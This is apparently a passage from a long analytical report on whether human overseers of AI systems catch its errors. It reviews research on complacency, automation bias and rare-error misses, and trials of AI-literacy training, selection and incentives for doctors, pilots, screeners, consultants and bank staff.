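Complacency begins with where overseers look, before they have any evidence to judge. People with several things to watch have to divide their attention, and they look less at whatever has proved reliable because they seldom find problems there. They then discover fewer failures, so the system seems more reliable than it is, and they look even less. Unlike the vigilance decrement, this doesn't require fatigue, and it can happen to a driver who is wide awake but absorbed in a text message.

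*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) gave the first experimental evidence that this makes people detect fewer malfunctions. Forty participants flew a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine's reliability was constantly high or constantly low for some participants, and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants were catching substantially fewer of the missed malfunctions if the routine's reliability was constant than if it changed.

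When monitoring was the participants' only task, however, they detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how reliable the automation was. Complacency in this experiment therefore resulted from competition for attention. This suggests that giving overseers no other tasks could reduce complacency without training, although drivers find competing tasks for themselves. The sessions lasted only half an hour, though, and a person who only monitors for eight hours may experience the vigilance decrement instead.

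Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) concluded in their review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that complacency occurs in both naive and expert participants and that simple practice cannot overcome it. They made a stronger claim about automation bias, that neither training nor instructions can prevent it in individuals or teams. If both claims hold without qualification, they seriously weaken the reply to the critics.

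In the first claim, "simple practice" most naturally means doing the task for longer, which on a reliable system mostly gives people more experience of nothing going wrong. The claim doesn't rule out practice with planted failures, which would give people experience of failures. Finding complacency in experts also doesn't show that they are as complacent as novices. The claim about automation bias leaves less room for training to help, but training could still reduce a bias that "cannot be prevented", as even Green accepts.

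Research with experts later challenged the lumberjack effect, a broader claim that the more of a job automation does, the better people perform in routine operation and the worse they perform when the automation fails. A meta-analysis had supported the claim, but it included few studies of real operators in complex workplaces. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators on realistic control tasks in a full-scope simulator and did not find the trade-off. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, accepting that the effect was absent but denying that the study had properly tested for it. One disputed null result is weak evidence that experts are immune to the effect, but it does make it harder to generalize confidently from volunteers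 at a personal computer to professionals in a control room.

*Understanding Is Key* (2018), a study of railway signallers working with a real automated system, only partly reproduced the laboratory findings. Signallers who intervened little differed from the others mainly in how well they understood the automation, not in how reliable they thought it was. Those who understood it better and had more faith in it were more content to leave it unmonitored. They may have been right, if they knew when it needed no help, but a course that explains how an AI system works could also make staff watch it less.

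### What the mechanisms predict about employer measures

The mechanisms call for different remedies. The table shows what each theory most naturally predicts for selection, two kinds of training (instruction and practice), and incentives. These predictions are inferences, not experimental results.

| Cause of the lapse | Selection | Instruction | Practice | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention runs out | Helps if people differ in stamina | Little effect | Helps if detection becomes less effortful | Little effect without rest |
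| Boredom and mind-wandering | Helps if some people tolerate monotony better | May help people notice that they have drifted | Repetition may add to the boredom | Help, perhaps briefly |
| Higher threshold for rare errors | Helps if people differ in sensitivity or caution | Stressing that errors are rare may backfire | Helps if the practice cases contain many errors | Help if a miss costs more than a false alarm |
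| Complacency | Helps if some people check more by habit | Could raise or lower trust | Routine use makes it worse, and planted failures may help | Help if they reward checking |

Selecting suitable people does reasonably well here and needs no training. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017) reports that some people are predictably better than others at finding rare targets, and *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency. A bank could in principle choose its reviewers on such measures, but it would first need to show that the scores predict who catches faulty credit recommendations.

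*Individual differences* describes seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce misses of rare targets. Having two people search together did not help, nor did making people respond more slowly. The only method that worked was inserting bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, into long stretches where targets were rare and people got no feedback. This lends some support to practice at catching errors, because a practice session full of faulty outputs is much like such a burst. The method also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it lowered people's threshold for reporting a target without improving their ability to tell targets from non-targets. The benefit might therefore fade once staff return to work where errors are rare.

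Incentives can also help people find rare targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than the common ones. When rarity and reward had opposing effects, rarity had the stronger influence.

So subject expertise should help mainly by improving sensitivity. A radiologist who looks at the right part of an image will recognise more than a layperson, and may find the search less tiring. But these theories give no reason to think that knowing radiology makes a person check a system often enough once it has been right for a month.

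### Why supervision can get worse as the machine improves

As an AI system becomes more reliable, two of these mechanisms affect its overseers more, because errors become rarer and trust grows. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, modeled this problem for companies that test automated cars with safety drivers. In their model, the rate of failures that reach the road includes the rate at which the automation fails multiplied by the rate at which the supervisor reacts too late or wrongly. The second rate depends on the first, because people pay less attention to a machine that seldom fails. Koopman and Osyk distinguish five regions.

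1. The automation fails dangerously every few seconds. The company should stop the test and go back to development.
2. It fails moderately often but works most of the time. The supervisor expects trouble within minutes and tends to stay alert, so the main risks are a botched response and eventual fatigue.
3. It fails infrequently. The supervisor's attention drifts while failures are still common enough to be dangerous. Koopman and Osyk call this the "valley of degraded supervision".
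4. It fails very infrequently and detects most of its own failures in time to warn the driver. Even a rather disengaged driver may then be good enough.
5. It essentially never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to know how well the supervisor would do.

Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical, so they show how a valley could arise but not how deep it is in practice. They conclude that test companies should work harder to keep safety drivers vigilant and continually trained between the second region and the third, rather than relax supervision as the automation matures.

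An invented example shows how much training might achieve there. Uncaught failures per hour equal failures per hour times the share the overseer misses, where a botched response counts as a miss.

| | Failures per hour | Miss rate | Uncaught failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 1 in 100 | 5% | 0.0005 |
| Newer system, no extra training | 1 in 1,000 | 60% | 0.0006 |
| Newer system, training cuts misses by a quarter | 1 in 1,000 | 45% | 0.00045 |

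The newer system fails a tenth as often, yet uncaught failures are more frequent, at about one every 1,670 hours instead of one every 2,000. Training lowers the share of failures that overseers miss from 60% to 45%, which reduces uncaught failures to one every 2,220 hours. That is only 10% fewer than before the upgrade, even though the system is ten times as reliable. If training lowered the miss rate only to 52%, the public would be worse off than before the upgrade.

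Past the valley, where the system fails less than once in 2,000 hours, even an overseer who catches nothing lets through fewer failures than the alert overseer of the older system did. A company that can't lower its staff's miss rate might therefore do better to make the system more reliable, as long as it keeps the system out of use while its reliability is in the third region.

Whether AI overseers enter such a valley depends on how much their miss rate rises as failures become rarer. In the example, failures fall tenfold and the miss rate rises twelvefold, but the newer system would have been safer if the miss rate had risen less than tenfold. When targets became 50 times rarer in Wolfe and colleagues' search experiment, the miss rate rose only about fourfold, so missed targets fell from 3.5 per hundred searches to 0.3. For a loan officer who opens and checks every file, a more accurate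 AI system would therefore probably still mean fewer wrong decisions in total, even though the officer would catch a smaller share of the errors. However, the volunteers in the experiment had little opportunity to stop looking altogether. The danger is greater for people who can, such as drivers, or case reviewers who begin to approve files unread.

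## Experiments comparing professionals with lay people

If subject expertise protects people from wrong advice from AI, professionals should follow such advice less often than lay people doing the same task. Few experiments isolate the effect of expertise. Some give the two groups different tasks, so a difference in results may have other causes. Others include only professionals.

### Physicians and the public judging skin conditions

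*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports two online experiments, one with 623 members of the public and one with 153 primary care physicians. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

After a short tutorial on telling melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from harmless moles, each member of the public looked at 12 photographs and judged which of the two each one showed. An AI system gave its own answer for each photograph, and the researchers chose the photographs so that ten of its answers were right and two were wrong. Some participants saw only the system's answer and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the image regions that had influenced the answer, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model, wrote the explanations, and the researchers told it to justify whatever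 answer the system had given.

Average accuracy rose from 69.7% without the system to 75.8% with it, but the gain depended on the system usually being right.

| What participants saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Answer with heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
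| Answer with similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Answer with written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, links the 21-point loss to the fluency of the explanations. But people who saw only the answer lost more than two-thirds as much. Using a statistical model, Xu and colleagues estimate that a written explanation added about 5 points to the loss (95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 9). On these figures, an employer that removed the explanations from its software would still see most of the loss.

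The physicians had a harder task. They looked at photographs of various skin diseases and typed in up to three possible diagnoses. Without help, their first choice was correct only 11.5% of the time. The system was right in about 79% of cases, and its advice raised the physicians' accuracy by 21.5 percentage points on average. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy hardly changed, with or without an explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, quotes Xu's interpretation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while non-experts may use the AI's explanation to form their initial opinion.

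Explanations had a different effect on physicians. They gained 25.8 points from the answer alone and 17.7 from the answer with a written explanation, although DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) notes that the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians' confidence matched their accuracy more closely with written explanations, which could help an overseer decide when to ask a colleague.

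### Did the physicians resist, or did they have little to lose?

The physicians' steady accuracy is hard to interpret because they were wrong nearly nine times in ten without help. A physician could switch from one wrong diagnosis to another without changing the accuracy figures, so the physicians could have adopted many of the system's mistakes undetected. The public's task had only two possible answers, so anyone who switched to the system's wrong answer had previously been right, and the switch lowered accuracy.

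The results are consistent with physicians resisting the explanations, but also with physicians being as easily persuaded as the public. Members of the public who read written explanations lost 21.1 percentage points of accuracy, or about 30% of their correct answers if they started near the group's average of 69.7%. As a rough comparison, if physicians started at 11.5% on the cases where the system was wrong and also lost 30% of their correct answers, their accuracy would fall by only 3.5 points, to 8%. About 38 physicians saw written explanations, and each had two or three cases with wrong advice. That makes about 95 cases in all, so a loss of 3.5 points would be about three answers, which the experiment could easily miss. Counting how often physicians adopted the system's wrong diagnosis would be a better test.

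Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the two tasks are not directly comparable, and they also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students. They used "deferential" for participants who got cases right only when the system was right. After adjustment for other differences, the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 13 points. It was 7.3 points lower among participants who knew more about skin disease than among those who knew less. No members of the public did this harder task, so the results don't show whether students fall midway between the public and physicians.

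In the preprint, participants with 10 to 20 years of experience were deferential less often than those with one to three years, but participants with five to 10 years, or more than 20, did not reliably differ from the one-to-three-year group. Columbia DBMI nevertheless describes resilience as scaling directly with clinical experience.

Participants may also be labelled deferential because they don't know the answer. Someone who ignored the system completely and got 11.5% of cases right would have roughly a three-in-four chance of getting all of the two or three cases with wrong advice wrong, and would then usually count as deferential. The physicians may therefore have done better than the students because they knew more dermatology, not because they were more willing to distrust the system. Patients benefit either way, but the two explanations call for different training.

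Participants also answered three short puzzles that reward careful reasoning, such as working out when a patch of mould that doubles daily will cover half a loaf. Each extra point on this test was associated with 4.4 percentage points less deference. An employer could use such a five-minute test in selecting overseers, although a correlation among doctors and students doesn't show that it would identify better loan officers.

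### Seeing the AI's answer first

Half of the participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and the other half saw it from the start. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer came first. Columbia DBMI calls this a weak point in the protection that expertise gives. The evidence is thin because the physicians were divided among eight versions of the experiment, with about 19 in each, so a gap of 19 points amounts to three or four people. The public was also more deferential when the AI's answer came first, by 8.4 points on average, but that difference was not statistically significant. Final accuracy did not differ reliably between the two orders in either group.

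If the effect is real, employers could use it without training anyone, by having the software hide its recommendation until the reviewer has recorded a view. But the reviewer would then have to do the whole job on every case, which would remove much of the time saving the employer probably bought the system for. A driver could not work this way, because the car is already acting.

No manager was watching the physicians in this experiment, so whatever protected them was something they already had when it began. But each participant saw only 12 cases, and the system was wrong in about one in five of them, so we can infer little about an officer who has just seen four hundred correct recommendations in a row.

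### Radiologists with different amounts of experience

An earlier experiment with specialists found much larger effects. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The radiologists assigned each mammogram to a standard category according to how suspicious it looked. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

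| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the least experienced. But even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong, although they had trained for this task. The least experienced were also significantly more likely than the others to follow suggestions to rate a mammogram as more suspicious than it was.

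The experiment had no lay group and didn't measure how the same radiologists would have done without suggestions. The gap between the two columns would overstate the effect of bad advice if the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were harder than the rest. Even so, the gap is hard to reconcile with the idea that medical training makes people immune to bad advice. Unlike the physicians in the dermatology experiment, these radiologists started with high accuracy, and they lost much of it. This makes it more likely that the physicians' accuracy held steady partly because it was low to begin with. The radiologists may also have been more affected because their first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust the system.

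### Students and pilots in flight simulations

In both medical experiments the system always gave an answer, and the person had to reject it when it was wrong. Overseers also have to notice problems that a system doesn't flag. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier tested both kinds of failure in flight simulations.

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment with 80 undergraduates. Each flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes, using a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that needed a response. Half had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave six false instructions. The students with the aid knew that it could fail and that the gauges and map were always right.

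Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not announce, while students without it missed only 0.18. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six false instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. Yet they responded correctly to more events overall, 88.7 out of 100 compared with 83.7. As with the public in the dermatology experiment, automation improved average performance but made people perform worse when it failed.

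Undergraduates with the aid missed events because they no longer checked the gauges often enough, not because they lacked the ability. After a short practice, those without the aid caught 97% of these events.

A second experiment with 144 students, working alone or in pairs, tested several remedies. Students who were told only that they could check the aid's instructions obeyed an average of 3.84 of the six false instructions. Those who were told that they must check obeyed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those who were taught about the two typical errors and how to avoid them obeyed 2.59, about a third fewer than the first group. Neither an on-screen reminder to verify each instruction nor a second crew member helped. None of the remedies reduced the number of unannounced events that students missed.

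This is evidence that brief instruction about automation can help people without professional expertise. It reduced obedience to false instructions from 64% to 43%, at least in a session immediately afterwards. But it did not help them catch failures that the system did not report, which are the ones a driver most needs to catch.

*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes parallel experiments with students and commercial pilots, and reports that automated aids can disrupt how even very experienced people make decisions. The experiments don't allow a fair comparison between the groups, because each had a different flight task, but they do show that being a qualified pilot is not enough to prevent errors with these aids.

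Expertise may even have contributed to some of these errors. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, recounts simulations in which pilots shut down an engine after a fire warning. When they explained the decision, they "remembered" several other signs of fire that had not been present. Mosier attributes this to experience, which leads pilots to see what they expect to see. Xu thinks that experts catch errors by comparing the AI's answer with what they know, but these pilots seem to have used their knowledge to fill in evidence that supported the machine's warning.

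Years in a job also increase both a person's knowledge and their exposure to automation that works, and the two are easily confused. A senior pilot's greater knowledge of aircraft should help in catching errors, but more hours with working automation encourage complacency. This may be why experienced pilots appear more prone to miss events that the automation fails to announce. The physicians in the dermatology experiment had medical knowledge but had never used that AI system. After a year of using it, a hospital's physicians will have both medical knowledge and a long history of seeing the system be right.

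Professionals also need time to use what they know. In another study that Mosier describes, pilots who found conflicting information in the cockpit took longer and checked more information. Under time pressure, they searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses. An employer that hires experts but sets a tight quota may lose much of the benefit of their expertise.

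*Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors, although accountability that the researchers imposed had no significant effect.

### Civil servants, recruiters and bank staff

Many overseers under the AI Act will make decisions about applicants, claimants or borrowers, work that has little in common with flying or reading scans. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments on a task of this kind in the Netherlands, two with members of the public (605 and 904 participants) and one with 1,345 civil servants. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction about the teachers. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. Participants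 also received other information that cast doubt on the prediction.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias, because neither the public nor the civil servants followed the algorithm more than the human expert. This contradicts the medical results less than it seems to, because the experiments measured different things. Someone who accepts every bad prediction, whether it comes from an algorithm or a person, shows no automation bias on Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's measure but would do very badly in the dermatology experiment. Their comparison might matter to a bank that is replacing a human adviser with an algorithm, but a bank that wants its staff to catch errors needs to know how often they accept bad advice from any source.

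In the second experiment, however, members of the public were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about ethnic groups, while the civil servants were not. The civil servants took part soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert.

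If that explanation is right, knowing how an algorithm had failed protected the civil servants, rather than knowing about schools. AI literacy courses try to teach the same kind of knowledge, though a half-day course would probably make less of an impression than a scandal that brought down a government. But the researchers did not test the explanation. Civil servants might also have been more careful than the public to avoid appearing prejudiced, or the two groups might have differed before the scandal.

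Professionals did less well in an experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, recruited 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. They made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system that either discriminated or was programmed to be fair. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own prejudices still had some effect.

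These participants resemble the Act's overseers more closely than any others in these experiments, and their expertise did not solve the problem. One likely reason is that discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A loan officer who sees the system reject a woman's application can judge whether her income covers the repayments, but can't tell whether it would have accepted a man with the same finances. Finding that out requires comparing many decisions, and an employer can arrange such an audit whether or not its loan officers are experts.

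Motives may have mattered too. In follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the system. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, some lacked fitting intentions as well as epistemic access. The experiment had no lay group, so it did not test whether people without professional experience would have done worse.

### Newly trained airport screeners

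In the flight and medical experiments, the automation made errors often enough that people saw several in one session. Errors at work may be much rarer, and when errors are rare, people need stronger evidence before they report one. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013) examined whether professional training prevents this effect.

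In one experiment, 125 new US airport screeners searched images of simulated bags for threats as part of the final evaluation after their training. They worked without an AI system and completed five blocks. In the first three, at most 5% of bags contained a threat, and the screeners got no feedback. In the fourth, half of the bags contained a threat, and the screeners learned after each bag whether they had been right. The fifth block was like the first three.

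The screeners missed a larger share of the threats when threats were rare than when they were common, as untrained volunteers do in the laboratory. Ignorance and lack of supervision are unconvincing explanations, because the screeners had just learned what to look for and were being assessed. No untrained group searched the same bags, so we can't tell from this experiment how much training had reduced misses overall.

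The screeners performed better in the fifth block than in the first three and were more willing to report a threat. This suggests that a burst of frequent threats with feedback can help trained staff, not only laboratory volunteers. But all the screeners went through the blocks in the same order, so growing familiar with the test could explain some of the gain. The final block also came too soon after the burst to show whether the gain lasts.

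### Which errors expertise can catch

These results conflict less if expertise protects people mainly against errors that are visible in the case in front of them and that they look for. Unlike a layperson, a dermatologist who recognises a rash has a reason to reject a wrong diagnosis. This explanation fits the better performance of the most experienced radiologists, and perhaps the difference between the physicians and the medical students. But Skitka's students could read the gauges and didn't look at them, so knowing more about gauges would hardly have helped. The recruiters and bank staff couldn't have discovered how the system treated other applicants from a single application, however long they studied it.

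Instruction about AI can give people a reason to check, as it did for the students who learned about false instructions, but it can't teach them to recognise a skin disease. Combining medical expertise with AI training doesn't guarantee safety either. In a later trial, physicians who had taken a course on AI still lost accuracy when a chatbot gave them wrong advice.

An employer therefore gets subject expertise mostly by selecting people who already have it. A hospital can hire a dermatologist, but it can't train one with the sort of course that would satisfy Article 4 of the AI Act. If a company moves inexperienced staff into oversight and gives them a course on AI, they learn what is quick to teach but still lack the subject expertise that the medical experiments suggest is more useful against wrong advice.

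However, none of this gives employed overseers an obvious advantage over drivers, who also have subject expertise. The driver in San Antonio could recognise a car stopped in the middle of a highway without special knowledge, but needed to look at the road long enough to see it.

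## Trials of training in AI literacy and error-catching

Employers can hire people with subject expertise, but they will usually have to teach them about AI and give them practice at catching its errors. Researchers have begun to test both kinds of training. Most of the trials are small, and few include an untrained group for comparison, which limits what employers can conclude from them.

### Physicians with 20 hours of instruction

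*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 physicians who took part had all completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, which covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, an OpenAI chatbot, alongside conventional sources. The researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations for 22 of the physicians, chosen at random, and the other 22 got recommendations without errors.

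Three physicians who did not know which advice each participant had seen then marked the answers, giving credit for considering the right diagnoses, weighing the evidence and choosing sensible next steps. The group with error-free advice scored 84.9% on average and the group with flawed advice 73.3%, a difference of 14.0 percentage points after statistical adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

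These averages understate the effect of flawed advice on the cases that contained it, because half of the cases had sound advice in both groups. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with flawed advice got the first-choice diagnosis right in about 62% of the altered cases. According to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read the flawed advice was probably even larger.

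The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the errors as subtle but clinically significant ones that trained doctors should be able to identify. It also required hands-on practice in prompting and in evaluating content, but it doesn't mention drills in which physicians learned which errors they had missed. The course was therefore mainly instruction, though far more of it than in the half-day course that might satisfy Article 4.

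### What a trial without comparison groups leaves open

Every physician in the trial had taken the course. Physicians who hadn't might have lost the same 14 points, or they might have lost 30. The course was not enough to protect the physicians' scores, but it may have reduced the loss.

No group worked without AI either, so it isn't clear how far the wrong advice misled anyone. The group that saw wrong recommendations on the three altered cases also went without right ones. An earlier trial by the same team, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, suggests how much the loss of good advice could matter. The team randomly gave some of 60 AI-trained physicians access to a language model, while the rest had only conventional sources. Those with the model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. If good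 advice helped as much in the later trial, losing it in half of the cases would lower the average by nearly 14 points, the entire drop that Qazi and colleagues found.

So in principle, the physicians could have rejected every planted error and still scored as they did, because a physician can recognise a wrong diagnosis without knowing the right one. Some probably did follow the errors. Finding out how many would require counting the answers that matched the planted diagnosis. The same count would have settled what happened to Xu and colleagues' physicians. The close match between the two figures is also partly luck, since the cases in the two trials may have differed in difficulty.

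Nobody supervised or audited the physicians, and they faced no consequences for missing an error. The trial tested training alone, with no group that received only audits or both training and audits. It therefore can't show a hospital whether the course would achieve more if a senior doctor reviewed a sample of diagnoses every week, and the reply to the critics depends on whether it would.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, who research medical diagnosis, object that wrong information from a colleague does similar harm. This is a fair criticism of the term "automation bias". Nobody in the trial received the same wrong advice from a human, and when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc made that kind of comparison with Dutch civil servants, they found no extra deference to the algorithm. But a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch an AI system's errors is no safer because they would have missed a colleague's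 errors too. An AI system can also repeat one mistake in every hospital that uses it, unlike a single colleague.

The objection matters more for the content of training. If people defer to any confident, well-written advice, then a course on how language models work addresses the wrong problem. Practice in checking advice from any source against the evidence might be a better use of the 20 hours.

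### Using good advice and resisting bad advice

The team that ran the trial with 60 physicians concludes that AI education is critically needed. The design can't support that conclusion, because both groups had the education and only one had the AI. Comparing the results with those of a similar trial can't isolate the effect of the course either, because the two trials differed in too many other ways. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) studied 50 US physicians, who did not have to take an AI course to enter. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. The Pakistani physicians may have gained so much more because they had learned to use the model, but they also started from 42.6%, which left them much more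 to gain.

In both trials, the model did better alone than with a physician in charge of it. In the Pakistan trial, it scored 11.5 points higher than the trained physicians who could consult it. So these physicians left good advice unused, while those in the later trial may have accepted bad advice. A course that only made physicians more suspicious of the model would help them reject bad advice but lead them to use even less of its good advice.

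Overseers need to be able to tell good advice from bad, and a lecture may not teach them how. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, gave 185 second-year medical students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limits. The students then ranked possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26. Both of these groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy stayed the same, so how influenced students felt did not indicate whether the AI had improved their accuracy or reduced it. As in the physician trials, there was no comparison group without the lecture.

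### Consultants with and without training

A better comparison comes from a 2023 experiment at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) with 758 of its consultants, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026) analyse in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Of these, 373 had to recommend which of a hypothetical company's brands had the most potential for growth. The designers built the case so that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, would get it wrong. The case included a spreadsheet that looked complete and interview notes with details that changed the answer. One group of consultants worked without AI, another used GPT-4, and a third used GPT-4 after receiving videos and documents on how to use it well.

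| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Coherence of the argument (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 with training overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants with the overview did worst, scoring about 10 points below the untrained users of GPT-4. That gap is not conclusive, since chance alone would produce one that large in roughly 8% to 10% of such experiments. The evidence for a difference in time is stronger, and suggests that the overview led people to check less. MIT Sloan quotes Dell'Acqua's explanation that people would "kind of switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends". The consultants' reports also became more persuasive whether or not the answer was right, which would make errors harder for a second reviewer to catch.

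On tasks that GPT-4 could do well, such as proposing and marketing a new shoe, the same overview slightly raised the quality of the consultants' work, from 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10. A manager who judged the training by everyday output would therefore have called it a success. But the overview mainly taught people how to write prompts, so it is weak evidence against courses about AI's errors. It does give reason to be wary of "AI literacy" courses that mostly teach staff to get more out of the software.

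BCG also used several employer measures at once. It hires about 1% of applicants, and for this experiment it tied annual bonuses to performance, penalized the bottom 5% and commended the top 20% to their supervisors. Even with this selection, training and incentives, 40% of the trained consultants got the wrong answer. All three groups had the same incentives, so we can't tell whether results would have been worse without them, and BCG rewarded good work in general rather than catching AI errors. Still, the workplace did not make training effective here, and anyone who expects it to do so elsewhere has to explain why.

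### Instruction that included checking

A more encouraging result comes from a French school. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, compared pupils aged 13 to 15 who had attended a two-hour workshop with pupils who hadn't. The workshop explained why language models make mistakes and had pupils practise predicting whether a prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, trying it, judging the answer and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, 116 pupils solved science problems with a chatbot. For half the problems, the researchers suggested a prompt that left out important information.

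Pupils who took the workshop accepted these poor prompts 51.5% of the time, compared with 66.7% for the other pupils. When they accepted one, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the others. They were also better at judging whether the chatbot's answers were correct and scored modestly higher on the problems.

The result may differ from BCG's because the pupils practised checking, while the consultants studied prompting. But Clerc and colleagues assigned whole classes by timetable rather than randomising individual pupils, so the classes may have differed from the start. They also lost 46 of the original 162 pupils, including 27 who attended the workshop but missed the test. Teenagers completing a science worksheet are also in a different situation from loan officers, so the result may not carry over to the workplace.

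Training can also improve perception. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026) gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute talk on the visual signs of AI-generated images, such as waxy skin and impossible shadows. Each analyst judged one set of 40 images before the talk and another set of 40 after it, with the order of the sets reversed for some analysts.

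Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72%, mainly because analysts stopped mistaking real images for fakes. Both claims seem to come from misreading the study's statistics. The 9 points is how much more one group improved than the other. Since both groups heard the talk, that difference mostly reflects set A being easier than set B. Averaging the two groups' improvements from the same published estimates gives a gain of 5 or 6 points. By this calculation, accuracy rose by about 8 points on AI-generated images and only about 3 on real ones.

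The smaller gain still looks real. In a separate analysis that averaged over both orders, the analysts' sensitivity, their ability to tell the two kinds of image apart, rose by 0.36 standard deviations, with no reliable change in their threshold for calling an image fake. Earlier trials with photographs of faces had worse results. In one that Kamali and colleagues cite, training raised accuracy on fake faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5. In another, written checklists without example images produced no significant improvement.

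All the analysts heard the talk before the second test, so practice on the first 40 images may account for part of the gain. They also had unlimited time and no other tasks. They learned what to look for, which resembles subject expertise, but the trial did not test whether they would keep looking after months of images that were nearly all real.

An employer may not be able to tell from AI-literacy questionnaires whether its overseers have improved. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who role-played the training of a language model scored higher on an AI-literacy scale than a control group, with the largest difference on understanding data, but they did not score reliably higher on recognising when AI was trying to persuade them. Clerc and colleagues found that pupils' answers about their own use and understanding of AI did not reliably predict how they behaved with a chatbot.

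### Practice with planted failures

The physicians and consultants learned about AI mostly from courses and materials. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested whether experiencing failures in training works better than hearing about them. In the study, 24 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. All the students practised finding faults by hand and were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it.

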